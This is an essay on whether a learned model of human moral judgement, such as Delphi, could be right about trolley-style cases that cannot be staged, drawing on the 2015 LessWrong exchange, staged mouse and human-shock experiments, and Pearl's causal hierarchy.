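# Would a learned model of human moral judgement give the right verdicts on cases that cannot be staged?

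## What is the question, and what would count as a right answer?

The trolley problem is a family of imagined cases in moral philosophy in which somebody can save five people by doing something that kills one. Philippa Foot introduced it in a 1967 article about abortion. In one of her cases, the driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five men on one track and towards one man on another. In another, a judge can save five hostages from a mob by having an innocent man executed. As Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Foot wanted to know why we accept sacrificing one life for five in the tram case but are appalled by it in the judge's case.

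Most of the discussion now relies on three later cases. In the switch case, a runaway railway car is heading towards five people. A man beside the track can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, there is no side track. The man is standing on a bridge over the track next to a person heavy enough to slow the car, and he can save the five by pushing that person into its path. The loop case is the switch case with a side track that curves back towards the five, so the diverted car would reach them if hitting the one person did not stop it.

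People accept the sacrifice most readily in the switch case, less readily in the loop and least on the footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put all three cases to 70,000 visitors to a website and asked what the man should do in each. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to flip the switch, 72% to divert the car onto the loop and 51% to push. The order was the same in every country, but the percentages differed a good deal. Respondents in the United States were much readier to sacrifice the one than those in China or Japan. The respondents were volunteers, and of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32, so the 51% is a poor guide to what people in general think about pushing. *Virtual Morality*, a psychology paper on moral judgement and action, describes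 the usual result as majority disapproval of pushing.

The loop case tests a natural explanation of the pattern, that the man on the footbridge uses the heavy person, whereas the man at the switch merely fails to spare somebody. Thomson's article *The Trolley Problem* (1985) proposed that an agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. The footbridge case meets this condition and the switch case does not. The loop case also meets it, since without a body on the side track the car comes round and kills the five. Yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, and concluded that diverting the car is permissible in both the switch and loop cases. Her own explanation was that shoving someone off a bridge infringes that person's rights even if no harm follows, while turning a trolley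 onto another track does not in itself infringe anybody's. The three cases are difficult for anyone who hopes to predict moral judgement, because the answers shift by thirty percentage points even though the number of deaths stays the same and the physical differences are small.

All these answers are verdicts, judgements that an act is right, wrong, permissible or impermissible. A learned model of moral judgement is a computer system fitted to many recorded verdicts so that it can output verdicts on further cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgements, most of them from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. A user types in a short description and Delphi returns a short answer. It answers that "killing a bear" is wrong. For killing a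 bear to save a child it answers "it's okay", and for killing a bear to please a child, "it's wrong".

Delphi's performance is impressive for a model that learned from examples alone. But Jiang and colleagues released its judgements without endorsing them as correct, and they describe Delphi as a predictor of what their participants would say. If someone enters the footbridge case, we need to decide what Delphi's answer is supposed to be right about before we can ask whether it is right.

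### An argument in a comment thread

In July 2015, two people argued about this question under a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The post, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, described a weakness in several proposals for making powerful AI systems safe: each relies on a process that stops when it meets its own standard. One commenter thought the whole approach was mistaken because writing down rules for moral reflection only records our confusion. They preferred to drop moral philosophy and specify a computation that matches human moral psychology as it is.

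A critic asked whether such a model would get counterfactuals right, and whether it would change under new conditions as human judgement would. The modeller replied that of course it would, if it was a correct model. The critic agreed, but then asked how building a correct model differs from solving moral philosophy, if the model must get "a bunch of counterfactuals correct" and not merely match a dataset.

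The modeller gave two answers. The first was that causal models get counterfactuals right by design, because they represent the mechanisms behind the data and so can be used to predict what would change if something were altered. The second was that the aim is to replace moral philosophy with a science of how humans evaluate things, and to derive from it an explicit theory of morality that does not depend on intuition or on how a situation is framed. The critic was not persuaded and replied that human intuition would still be the only thing to check the model against, especially for counterfactuals, "since it would be unethical to actually set up trolley problems."

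The critic has found a gap in the modeller's account. The modeller explained "right by design" as capturing behaviour across controlled experiments, but nobody is allowed to run the footbridge experiment. A correct causal model would give the right answer about the footbridge, though it is unclear how anyone would recognise that their model was correct.

The two then disagreed about intuition. The modeller said the target was "System 2", psychologists' label for slow, deliberate thinking, rather than the fast and biased reactions of "System 1". But by intuition the critic meant people's ability to give answers without knowing how they arrived at them. The critic argued that we can check deliberate reasoning in logic and probability against an agreed external standard. Ethics has no agreed standard, so a theory that ignored people's unexplained answers might be clear and consistent and still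 persuade nobody. The modeller replied that the project was meant to supply the standard, and that ethical theories are maps of how people would evaluate things if they were fully informed and rational, both individually and together. Another comment denied that there is anything for such maps to describe.

The critic and the modeller both said they wanted a correct model, but the critic was talking about the answers people give now, and the modeller about the answers people would give under conditions nobody has ever been in.

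### Four things a model could be right about

It helps to separate four targets. The example here uses an imagined respondent, Marta, and a learned model that outputs "it's wrong" for pushing in the footbridge case. The facts about Marta in the table are invented to show how the targets can differ.

| Target | What it is | Marta on the footbridge case | The output "it's wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
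| Vignette verdict | The verdict a person gives after reading a description of the case | She reads it on her phone and answers that he should push | Wrong |
| On-the-spot response | What the person would judge or do if the case really happened in front of them | She would not push, and would be horrified by anyone who did | Right |
| Reflective verdict | The verdict the person would give with full information and after careful thought | She would conclude that pushing is permissible | Wrong |
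| Correct verdict | The verdict that is true or justified, if there is one, whatever anyone thinks | If Thomson is right about rights, pushing is wrong | Right, if so |

The vignette (a short written description that people are asked to judge) is the easiest target, but the model's output still has to match the judgements of a particular person or group. In the sample that Awad and colleagues collected, the average country split almost evenly over pushing, so no single answer could match much more than half of the respondents there. By Thomson's account, everyone she put the case to said that pushing was impermissible, so "It's wrong" would have matched all of them. The wording of the question also matters. Thomson asked what the agent may do, and Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do. Suppose someone thinks, as Thomson did in 1985, that a bystander may turn the trolley but has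 no duty to. Shown two pictures and asked what the man should do, that person could reasonably click on either.

The on-the-spot response includes both what a person judges and what they do, and a person might well judge that pushing was right but be unable to push. Whether people like Marta are common is an empirical question. *Virtual Morality* calls the relationship between moral judgement and action unclear, and researchers have since tried to stage milder dilemmas to find out.

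The reflective verdict is harder to determine, because reflection can go either way. Awad and colleagues name two features that make pushing the man harder to accept than flipping a switch. His death is a means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the agent uses personal force. Suppose Marta at first disapproved of the push, then noticed that most of her reluctance came from the thought of her hands on the man's back. She might decide that physical contact should not matter so much, and change her mind. Or she might consider Thomson's variant, in which the man is leaning on a low handrail and wobbling the rail would tip him over. Thomson thought this would be no more permissible than shoving him. If Marta agrees, she can conclude that her disapproval did not depend on contact, and keep it. Philosophers who have spent years on these cases still disagree about how much of the ordinary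 pattern of judgements to keep. Joshua Greene, whose position Lillehammer summarises, argues that trolley research has exposed patterns in moral thought that fail under critical scrutiny, while Frances Kamm defends the permissibility of switching with a principle about goods that people bring about improperly.

In 1985 Thomson held that the bystander may flip the switch, but she later came to deny it. William FitzPatrick, in a chapter that Lillehammer introduces, argues that she should have kept her original view. A model that output "permissible" for the switch case would have matched Thomson's considered verdict in 1985 but not her later one, though the facts of the case were the same.

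The remaining verdict is the correct one. The man should push if only the number of deaths matters, but not if rights can override such totals, as Thomson believed. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives a reason to doubt that the correct verdict is the same as the reflective one, though the modeller comes close to equating them when describing evaluation under full information. A person who revises their moral views until they are consistent stops when they are satisfied with them. Somebody torn between preserving human cultures and protecting individual freedom could get there quickly by dropping one of the two values, and would be unlikely to take it up again. The resulting views would be stable but might be bad. Someone who equates the two verdicts can reply that full information and careful thought, properly understood, exclude such shortcuts. Perhaps they do, but it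 is hard to see how to spell out "properly understood" without some view of which ways of changing one's mind are good.

For the footbridge case, researchers can observe only the vignette verdict. To observe the on-the-spot response, they would have to put lives at risk or wait for a very unusual accident. They can get some evidence about the reflective verdict by giving people more facts and more time and then asking again. But the new answer is still a verdict after only some reflection, and Thomson's change of mind is a reason not to treat any particular stopping point as final. People can argue about the correct verdict, and may even know it, but they can't establish it by survey.

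Almost all of Delphi's training data belong in the first row of the table. Jiang and colleagues connect their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to gather many people's judgements on many cases and look for the pattern behind them. Rawls later decided that a second step was needed, in which principles also correct the judgements, and the two are adjusted to each other until they fit. This method is known as reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not complete both steps. We would need a further argument to count Delphi's output on the footbridge as right about anything other than what people would say on reading the case.

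### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual", which started the forum argument, has two senses. In one sense, a counterfactual case is one that has not happened. The footbridge case is an example, as far as anybody knows. People can still read a vignette about such a case and give real verdicts, so testing a model against those verdicts poses no special difficulty.

In the other sense, a counterfactual concerns the judge. Marta read the footbridge vignette and answered "push". What would she have said if the vignette had put the heavy person on a side track, or if she had read the loop case first? The act she judges may be ordinary. We can also ask whether someone who thinks it acceptable to kill a bear to save a child would have objected if the purpose had been to please the child. Delphi predicts a judgement for each description, but any one participant need not have judged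 both descriptions.

What a judge would have said under other conditions is also hard to establish, for reasons unrelated to danger. The visitors whom Awad and colleagues studied each answered all three cases in random order, so we know what each person said about both the loop and the footbridge. We don't know what a visitor who saw the footbridge first would have said about the loop had the loop come first. Because the order was random, researchers can compare the average answers of people who saw the cases in different orders, but those averages don't show how any one person would have answered in a different order.

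The two commenters switched between these senses. The critic first asked whether the model would change as the original would. That question was about the judge, as was the modeller's claim for causal models. The remark about the ethics of setting up trolley problems was about cases that have not happened. A causal model of Marta might predict exactly how her answers change when an experimenter rewrites the vignette, and still be wrong about what she would do if she were actually on a bridge.

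## Can trolley-style cases be staged, and what happened when researchers tried?

No ethics board would let a researcher put lives at risk to find out what Marta would do on a real footbridge. Replacing death with a milder harm, such as a painful electric shock, solves only part of the problem. Anyone who might receive the shock would have to give informed consent beforehand, whereas the man on the footbridge has agreed to nothing. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) gives this as a reason for experimenting with mice, on the grounds that "voluntary victims" would distort a basic premise of the dilemma.

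How much consent matters depends on why pushing the man is wrong, if it is. On Thomson's account, pushing him infringes his rights. People can usually waive a right, as a boxer does by stepping into the ring, so volunteers who agree to a shock may have removed what made the original act objectionable. For someone who counts only the total harm, two shocks are worse than one with or without consent. An experiment with volunteers would therefore reproduce the dilemma fairly well as that person understands it, but rather poorly as Thomson does.

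Choices between lives do occur outside the laboratory. Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19*, point to the intensive care staff who had to ration life-saving resources at the height of the pandemic. But the switch, loop and footbridge cases are designed to test how changing one detail affects a judgement, and nobody can rerun a decision in intensive care with one detail changed.

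Experimenters have therefore had to give up the danger of death, the human victims, honesty with participants, or the reality of the situation altogether. They had good reason to try. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worried that studies of sacrificial dilemmas (cases where harming one person spares several) lack realism. People who read about a trolley may not think as they would if they faced a hard choice.

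### Five mice and one mouse

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets had 208 students at Ghent University fill in an online questionnaire containing ten written trolley-style dilemmas. For each dilemma, the students rated on a five-point scale how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person, and separately how appropriate it would be to refuse. They also answered questions measuring empathy, psychopathic tendencies and enjoyment of hard thinking, all of which earlier studies had linked to people's answers on such dilemmas. One to two weeks later, the researchers invited each student to the laboratory. Fifteen did not come, one withdrew on learning what the experiment involved, and 192 took part.

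The room contained an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The timer then started, but no mouse received a shock, whatever the student did, and a second experimenter explained this immediately afterwards. A separate group of 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the laboratory scene and said whether they would press the button.

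Of the students who stood in front of the cages, 16% let the shock go to the five mice, while 34% of those who only imagined the scene said they would. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would turn up less than 2% of the time (p = .017).

Bostyn and colleagues thought this result was a problem for Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which says that emotional alarm inclines people to refuse the sacrifice and deliberate calculation inclines them to accept it. Live animals should be more upsetting than imagined ones, so the theory seems to predict more refusals in the laboratory. This argument is not decisive, because the five mice were also alive and visible, and concern for them could have moved students to press the button.

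The researchers also tested whether the questionnaire predicted individual choices. They report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing the button rise with each unit of approval for sacrifice on the questionnaire. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. For the imagined mice the ratio was 2.14 (p = .030), so students who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to say they would press. For the apparently real mice it was 1.35 (p = .406), too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The data were 5.6 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one (a Bayes factor of 5.6).

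None of the personality measures predicted the laboratory choice either. Psychopathic tendencies were associated with approval of sacrifice on paper, as in earlier research, but not with pressing the button. However, students who had approved more of sacrifice in their written answers pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. Only about 31 of the 192 students (16%) refused to press the button, so there were few refusals for any questionnaire to predict.

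During the debriefing, the experimenters asked students how sure they had been that the mice would not be shocked. Only 12 of 198 said they had been completely sure (the total is slightly larger than the 192 whose choices the researchers counted). But the average was 55.1%, so students on the whole thought it slightly more likely than not that the mice would be unharmed. In defence of the study, Bostyn and colleagues report that only four of those 12 denied feeling uncomfortable, that average discomfort was 5.34 on a seven-point scale, and that leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

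Hindsight may have inflated the 55%, because students gave the figure after the timer had run out, in the same conversation in which they learned that the mice were fine. Even so, a student who thinks there is about an even chance that anything will happen is less certain of the outcome than the man at the switch, who can see the railway car coming.

### What the critics disputed

*Psychological Science*, which published the experiment, later printed four commentaries and a reply, Bostyn and Roets's *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019).

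Evans and Brandt (2019) objected to the comparison between the two groups. A relationship can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when it is equally strong in both, particularly when the groups are small. To show that written answers predict imagined choices better than real ones, a researcher has to test the difference between the two relationships directly. Evans and Brandt ran that test and found no significant difference (p = .32). When they combined the two groups, approval of sacrifice in the written answers did predict pressing the button. Their Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by about 3.5 to 1, but they calculated that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

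Bostyn and Roets accepted that their data could not settle this and called their failure to plan for the test a missed opportunity. They still thought the laboratory group was informative by itself, because it was large enough to have a 97% chance of revealing a relationship as strong as the one for the imagined mice. That is a fair defence against the claim that they missed a strong relationship, but they could easily have failed to detect a weak one, such as the 1.35 they observed. They calculated a second Bayes factor, 5.11, in favour of the written answers relating more closely to imagined choices than to real ones. This figure seems to compare a difference in that direction with a difference in the opposite direction, so it is not evidence against there being no difference.

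Plunkett and Greene (2019) suspected that the data already showed a relationship between the students' ratings and their laboratory choices. Each student had rated both options in every dilemma, and Bostyn and colleagues had entered the two ratings into their analysis separately. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure how strongly each student preferred the sacrifice. This measure predicted the laboratory choices with an odds ratio of 1.56 and p = .077. The p-value is above the usual threshold of .05, but falls below it if one tests only for a relationship in the expected direction. The Bayes factor was 0.95, which is almost no evidence for or against a relationship.

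Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting one rating from the other discards information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds both inappropriate. Subtraction also assumes that the two ratings vary equally and matter equally, and in their data the ratings don't vary equally. On either analysis, though, the written answers were at best a weak guide to what a particular student did.

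Plunkett and Greene's larger complaint was that Bostyn and colleagues had misunderstood what trolley cases are for. The contrast between the switch and the footbridge is meant to reveal competing processes within each person. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, has a similar purpose. It is meant to reveal how everyone's vision works, and nobody criticises it for failing to predict who has good eyesight. If everyone approved of switching and disapproved of pushing, there would be no differences between people to predict, but the contrast would still need an explanation.

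This defence supports some uses of a learned model more than others. A model that reproduced the contrast between the two cases would have captured something real about moral thinking, even if it was useless for predicting which students would press a button. But the defence doesn't show that Marta's vignette verdicts can tell us what she would do on the bridge.

Another group of commentators accepted the findings but denied that moral psychology should aim mainly at predicting behaviour. Very few people will ever have to choose whom to sacrifice, but we often judge others who make such choices, and hypothetical dilemmas can show how we judge them. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed, but thought that trolley-like choices are more common than the commentators supposed. They gave white lies as an example, since telling one also means committing a wrong for the sake of a greater good.

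### Does real harm make people readier to act?

Researchers had staged trolley problems with real stakes before the mouse experiment. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, the last of the four commentaries, Colman, Gold and Pulford describe several of their own. In one from 2014, the researchers had set aside meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage, and participants could click a switch so that one child would lose a meal instead of five children. People were less willing to do this in reality than in a hypothetical version, the opposite of the result with the mice.

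| Experiment | Redirected the harm when it was real or seemed real | Said they would when they imagined it |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Ghent students | 84% | 66% |
| Meals for Ugandan children, British participants | 80% | 91% |
| Meals for Ugandan children, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% |

Bostyn and Roets regretted not having cited this work, but doubted that it was comparable with theirs. The meals existed only because of the study, so the children gained whatever participants chose. The children were also on another continent and would not feel the loss of any meals until weeks later, whereas the mice were in the room and about to be hurt. These are sensible reasons to expect different results, but they also limit what anyone can infer about the footbridge case. If going from lost meals to electric shocks can reverse the effect of making a choice real, going from electric shocks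 to deaths might reverse it again.

The victims differed too. Bostyn and colleagues had argued that people treat animals much as they treat humans outside their own group, and that the dilemma involves the same moral conflict whether the victims are animals or humans. Colman and colleagues doubt that the parallel extends to trolley problems.

Virtual reality avoids the ethical obstacles because a simulation can include any victim and any kind of death. Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, put people into simulated dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues report that both teams found people more willing to sacrifice the one in the simulation than on paper. The mouse experiment found a difference in the same direction. But participants in a headset know that nobody will die, and they may push a simulated man more readily because he is simulated. Bostyn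 and colleagues noted that nobody had shown that the extra willingness came from greater realism. Their own mouse experiment gives some support to that explanation, while the Ugandan meals study gives some evidence against it.

FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) used real harm to human beings, but asked whether people would hurt someone for money. Participants could give up cash to spare another person mild electric shocks. When they imagined the situation, they said they would give up more than they did when the shocks were real. Colman and colleagues suggest this reflects a "hot-cold empathy gap", the economist George Loewenstein's term for people's failure, while calm, to foresee how strong feelings will affect their choices. They think it could also explain the mouse result. However, FeldmanHall's participants had a selfish reason to let the shocks happen, which the mouse students lacked,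 so the two results may have little in common except that people predicted their own behaviour badly.

Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which used money instead of lives. Each bag on a trolley track stood for another participant's one-dollar bonus, which was lost if the trolley hit the bag. The 301 participants made choices in 15 such scenarios, knowing that one choice might be carried out and that the decision-maker's own dollar was safe. All of them had answered ordinary life-and-death trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those whose earlier answers had always minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise the lost bonuses in every scenario.

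The connection may not be specific to trolley problems, though. Some of the 15 scenarios had money on only one track, so anyone who cared about the other participants could see what to do. When Dickinson kept only the scenarios with something to lose on both tracks, the connection shrank to 7 points and narrowly missed significance (p = .058, testing only in the expected direction). The drop from 13 to 7 could be chance, since Evans and Brandt's point about comparing relationships applies here too. As in the mouse experiment, personality measures that had predicted people's hypothetical answers did little to predict their choices when something was at stake.

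### Real shocks for human volunteers

Colman and colleagues also criticised the mouse experiment for deceiving its participants. Experimental economists have prohibited deception since the 1990s because they think people who learn about it stop believing what experimenters tell them. Students know about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake, so Colman and colleagues wondered whether the participants or the experimenters were the ones deceived. Bostyn and Roets answered that a student's doubts during those 20 seconds depended on how believable the set-up was, so really shocking the mice afterwards would not have changed those doubts. They conceded that deception might make people more suspicious in later studies.

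Their next major experiment used real shocks on people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes the procedure. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including the classic trolley case and one about a general who can bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could do nothing, or could walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to send the shock to them instead.

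The hypothetical answers predicted what people went on to do. The paper's abstract describes the prediction as moderate, and Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". So Plunkett and Greene were probably right to distrust the null result with the mice, and Bostyn and Roets were probably right that any relationship was too weak to tell us much about an individual. A larger team that included Bostyn and Roets also published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. Dickinson describes the results of the attempts with mice as mixed.

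The researchers varied how close participants were to the people they might hurt. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants, describes this as a contrast between "personal" action at close quarters and "impersonal" action from a distance. Closeness had no significant effect on choices, and neither did the gender of the potential victims, which the second study varied. The result for closeness is a little surprising if personal force is part of what makes people object to the push on the footbridge. But pressing a button on somebody's shoulder is much gentler than shoving them off a bridge. The participants were also redirecting a threat, as the man at the switch does, rather than using somebody's body to stop it.

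After choosing, the participants watched the shocks. They then faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict their second. This can be true even though two thirds of people chose the same way twice. Suppose that 79% of people pick the more popular option in each round and that the two rounds are unrelated. Then 0.79 × 0.21, or about 17%, pick it only in the first round, and another 17% pick it only in the second. About a third of the participants would switch, and the other two thirds would repeat their choice simply because one option was popular.

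Their reasons included more than minimising harm or refusing to cause it. Some wanted to avoid responsibility and leave the matter to fate, since chance had decided who sat where. Others thought that pain was easier to bear in company, and that the person sitting alone was already worse off than the pair. A standard trolley vignette doesn't indicate whether the five people on the track comfort each other. Readers may fill in such details differently or never think of them, whereas participants in the room could see who was sitting with whom.

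Consent remains a problem. The published abstract calls the people in the chairs "confederates", meaning that they were working with the researchers, and Bostyn calls them volunteers. The experiment is therefore open to an objection that Bostyn and colleagues raised in 2018. A participant who redirected the shock to a volunteer might well refuse to redirect it to a stranger who had not consented. The mouse experiment avoided this problem by using victims that cannot consent, but it had to replace humans with mice and deceive the students. Neither experiment staged the footbridge case.

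### Judging and doing

The mouse experiment measured three different things. The ten written dilemmas asked for a verdict on how appropriate a sacrifice would be, the imagined version of the laboratory scene asked for a prediction ("Would you press the button?"), and the version with real cages recorded only whether students pressed it. Colman and colleagues pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues could not establish a discrepancy between judgement and behaviour without asking the students at the cages whether pressing was morally appropriate. Such experiments therefore don't test whether people tell the truth about their moral views.

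Colman and colleagues collected both moral judgements and actions in a 2015 experiment with the Ugandan meals. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch. Others had to drag a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat, to imitate the footbridge case. Significantly more people judged the act permissible with the switch than with the photograph, which is the usual pattern for vignettes, but there was no significant difference in how many people did it. The researchers warn that this does not prove the two rates equal. They also found that people's judgements about whether the act was right were related to what they did.

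If one of these participants judged it wrong to drag the photograph and dragged it anyway, the verdict may have been insincere. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to display their virtue. But the participant may also have been sincere and acted against the verdict, out of sympathy for the five hungry children or a wish to get the task over with. People often do things they believe to be wrong, and we don't normally conclude that they never believed it.

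A verdict of "permissible" is even harder to refute by watching what somebody does. If a student thinks that she may shock the single mouse but has no duty to, she acts consistently whether or not she presses the button. Colman and colleagues make the related suggestion that people weigh other things besides permissibility when they decide how to act. A student might think pressing the button is acceptable but leave it alone because she does not want to be the one who hurts a mouse.

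Sometimes the verdict and the behaviour concern different cases. Someone who approves on paper of shocking one person instead of two, and then in the second round spares a volunteer who was shocked in the first, has not necessarily changed their mind, because the written dilemma involved no earlier round of shocks.

Being present can also change what people judge. Colman and colleagues report another experiment, from 2014, in which the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings. Moral judgements of the real scenario differed from judgements of the hypothetical one. This is more troubling for using vignette verdicts as a guide to on-the-spot responses, because it compares judgements with judgements. Both answers may still be sincere. Marta would be appalled on the bridge by the push she approved of on her phone, but she accurately reported what she thought when she read the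 vignette. Her refusal to push would not show that a model had learned her vignette verdict incorrectly.

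## What do recorded verdicts leave open about cases not yet judged?

Imagine a dataset of a million verdicts on cases like the switch case. In every case somebody can divert a threat from one group of people towards another, and only the numbers vary. Now take two rules that might lie behind the verdicts. Rule A permits an act if it saves more people than it kills. Rule B has the same condition, but adds that the act must not use anybody as a means of saving the others. (The dataset and both rules are invented.)

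Diverting a threat uses nobody, so the extra condition in Rule B never matters in this dataset. Both rules permit turning a trolley from five people towards one, and both forbid turning it from two people towards three. On the footbridge they disagree, since Rule A permits the push and Rule B forbids it. Bayes' theorem shows how little the million verdicts help:

P(A given data) / P(B given data) = [P(data given A) / P(data given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

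The two rules predict every recorded verdict equally well, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1. It stays at 1 even if respondents sometimes click the wrong button, as long as they do so equally often whichever rule they follow. Someone who thought the rules equally likely before seeing the data should still think so afterwards, even after another million verdicts of the same kind.

A learned model fitted to these verdicts would still produce an output for the footbridge case, but that output would depend on the model's inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. A method that favours short rules would probably arrive at Rule A. That rule might be right, but the recorded verdicts would not support it over other rules that fit them equally well. This problem is general, because infinitely many functions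 fit any finite set of observations, as van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

The obvious remedy is to ask people about the footbridge. If they forbid pushing one person to save five, we can reject Rule A. But if no case in the dataset involves more than a hundred people, the verdicts can't separate Rule B from a rule that allows using somebody once the number saved reaches a thousand. We could add a case with a thousand people, but another rule might set the threshold at a million. Such rules are worth considering because some philosophers think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake.

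Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a reason to expect the same trouble with serious moral theories. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arm. Either one is a fair guide to the other over the ordinary range, but not at the extremes. Alexander thinks the same is true of moral views, which he compares to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stations and then end far apart. Curing a sick person gives them both pleasure and what they want, so people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied wishes will both approve, but they will disagree about keeping somebody on a pleasure drug against their will.

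The footbridge case is not extreme in quite this way, because it has the same numbers as the switch case. It is unusual because using somebody's body without their consent prevents more harm than it does. In everyday life, using somebody that way nearly always does more harm than good, so a person who counts harms and a person who respects rights will both condemn it. Trolley cases are designed to make these two people disagree, and a dataset drawn from everyday life would contain few verdicts on cases that do.

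### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Wider coverage of cases would fill some of these gaps. Others would remain even with unlimited data on every case, because we are asking a different type of question from the one we can answer with those data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates them with everyday examples. The first level, seeing, concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, such as that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervening, concerns what happens if we change something, such as doubling a price. We can't predict that from past sales alone, since customers may behave differently at the new price. The third, imagining otherwise, concerns what would have happened if a particular case had gone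 differently, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how much answers can differ between the hierarchy's three levels. X = 1 means that a patient took the drug, and Y = 1 means that the patient survived.

| Level | Question about the drug | In symbols | Answer |
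|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many of those who took it survived? | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 74% |
| Intervening | How many would survive if everybody had to take it? | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 25% |
| Imagining otherwise | Of those who did not take it and died, how many would have survived on it? | P(Y would be 1 if X were 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0) | 2% |

In this example, a drug saves patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and kills all the others. It looks beneficial because doctors mostly gave it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have, and only 32% of the patients who did not take it survived. If nobody took the drug, 40% would survive, so forcing it on everyone would be disastrous.

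No experiment could produce the 2%, because the patients in question are dead. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it because they had written the causal model themselves. Such a model has unobserved background variables (such as a patient's resistance), observed variables, a function that determines each observed variable from the others, and probabilities for the background variables. They represent an intervention by replacing one of the functions with a constant, so that X is 1 for everyone. To represent what would have happened to a particular patient, they keep that patient's background variables the same and run the altered model.

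Scientists usually have only data, and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns how much of the model they can learn from it. In their terms, a higher level collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model about everything at the lower level also agrees with it about everything at the higher level. If imagining collapsed into intervening, a complete set of experiments would show what would have happened to each kind of patient. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, no such collapse occurs.

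"Almost every" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has probability 0 of being an exception. Exceptions still exist, just as a dart can land on a point it had zero probability of hitting. In one exception, X is a coin flip and Y always copies X. Experiments then determine everything, because no two people can respond to X differently. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to intervening.

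The theorem does not prove that moral judgement is a typical case, because the human mind was not drawn at random from a mathematical space. If everybody always followed Rule A, each vignette would get approval from all respondents or none, and experiments would reveal what each person would have said about any case we tested. Awad and colleagues collected divided answers, which leave much more room for hidden differences.

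Causal knowledge is still possible. Bareinboim and colleagues deny that the theorem is a general impossibility result, and spend much of their chapter on assumptions that allow higher-level conclusions from lower-level data. These assumptions are hard to justify. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that statistical evidence could never verify an assumption strong enough to take us, in general, from experimental results to counterfactuals. Knowing the order in which the variables take their values is not enough to take us there either.

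Two causal models can both fit behaviour in every controlled experiment and still make different predictions about what somebody would otherwise have done, so success in experiments does not guarantee that we have the correct model. This matters for the modeller's claim, in the forum argument, that causal models get counterfactuals right by design.

### What a vignette experiment changes

Some moral data show only correlations. Suppose that people on an advice forum condemn lies to employers more often than lies to parents. The relationship might explain the difference, but so might differences in who comments on each kind of story. Assigning vignettes to readers at random avoids this problem. If half the readers get the switch case and half get the footbridge case, and approval differs by more than chance would explain, then the difference between the texts caused the difference in approval.

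A randomised vignette study is a real experiment, but the experimenter intervenes only on the description of a situation. In Pearl's notation, the study estimates P(verdict given do(description = footbridge)). To find out what people would judge if the situation actually happened, we need P(verdict given do(situation = footbridge)).

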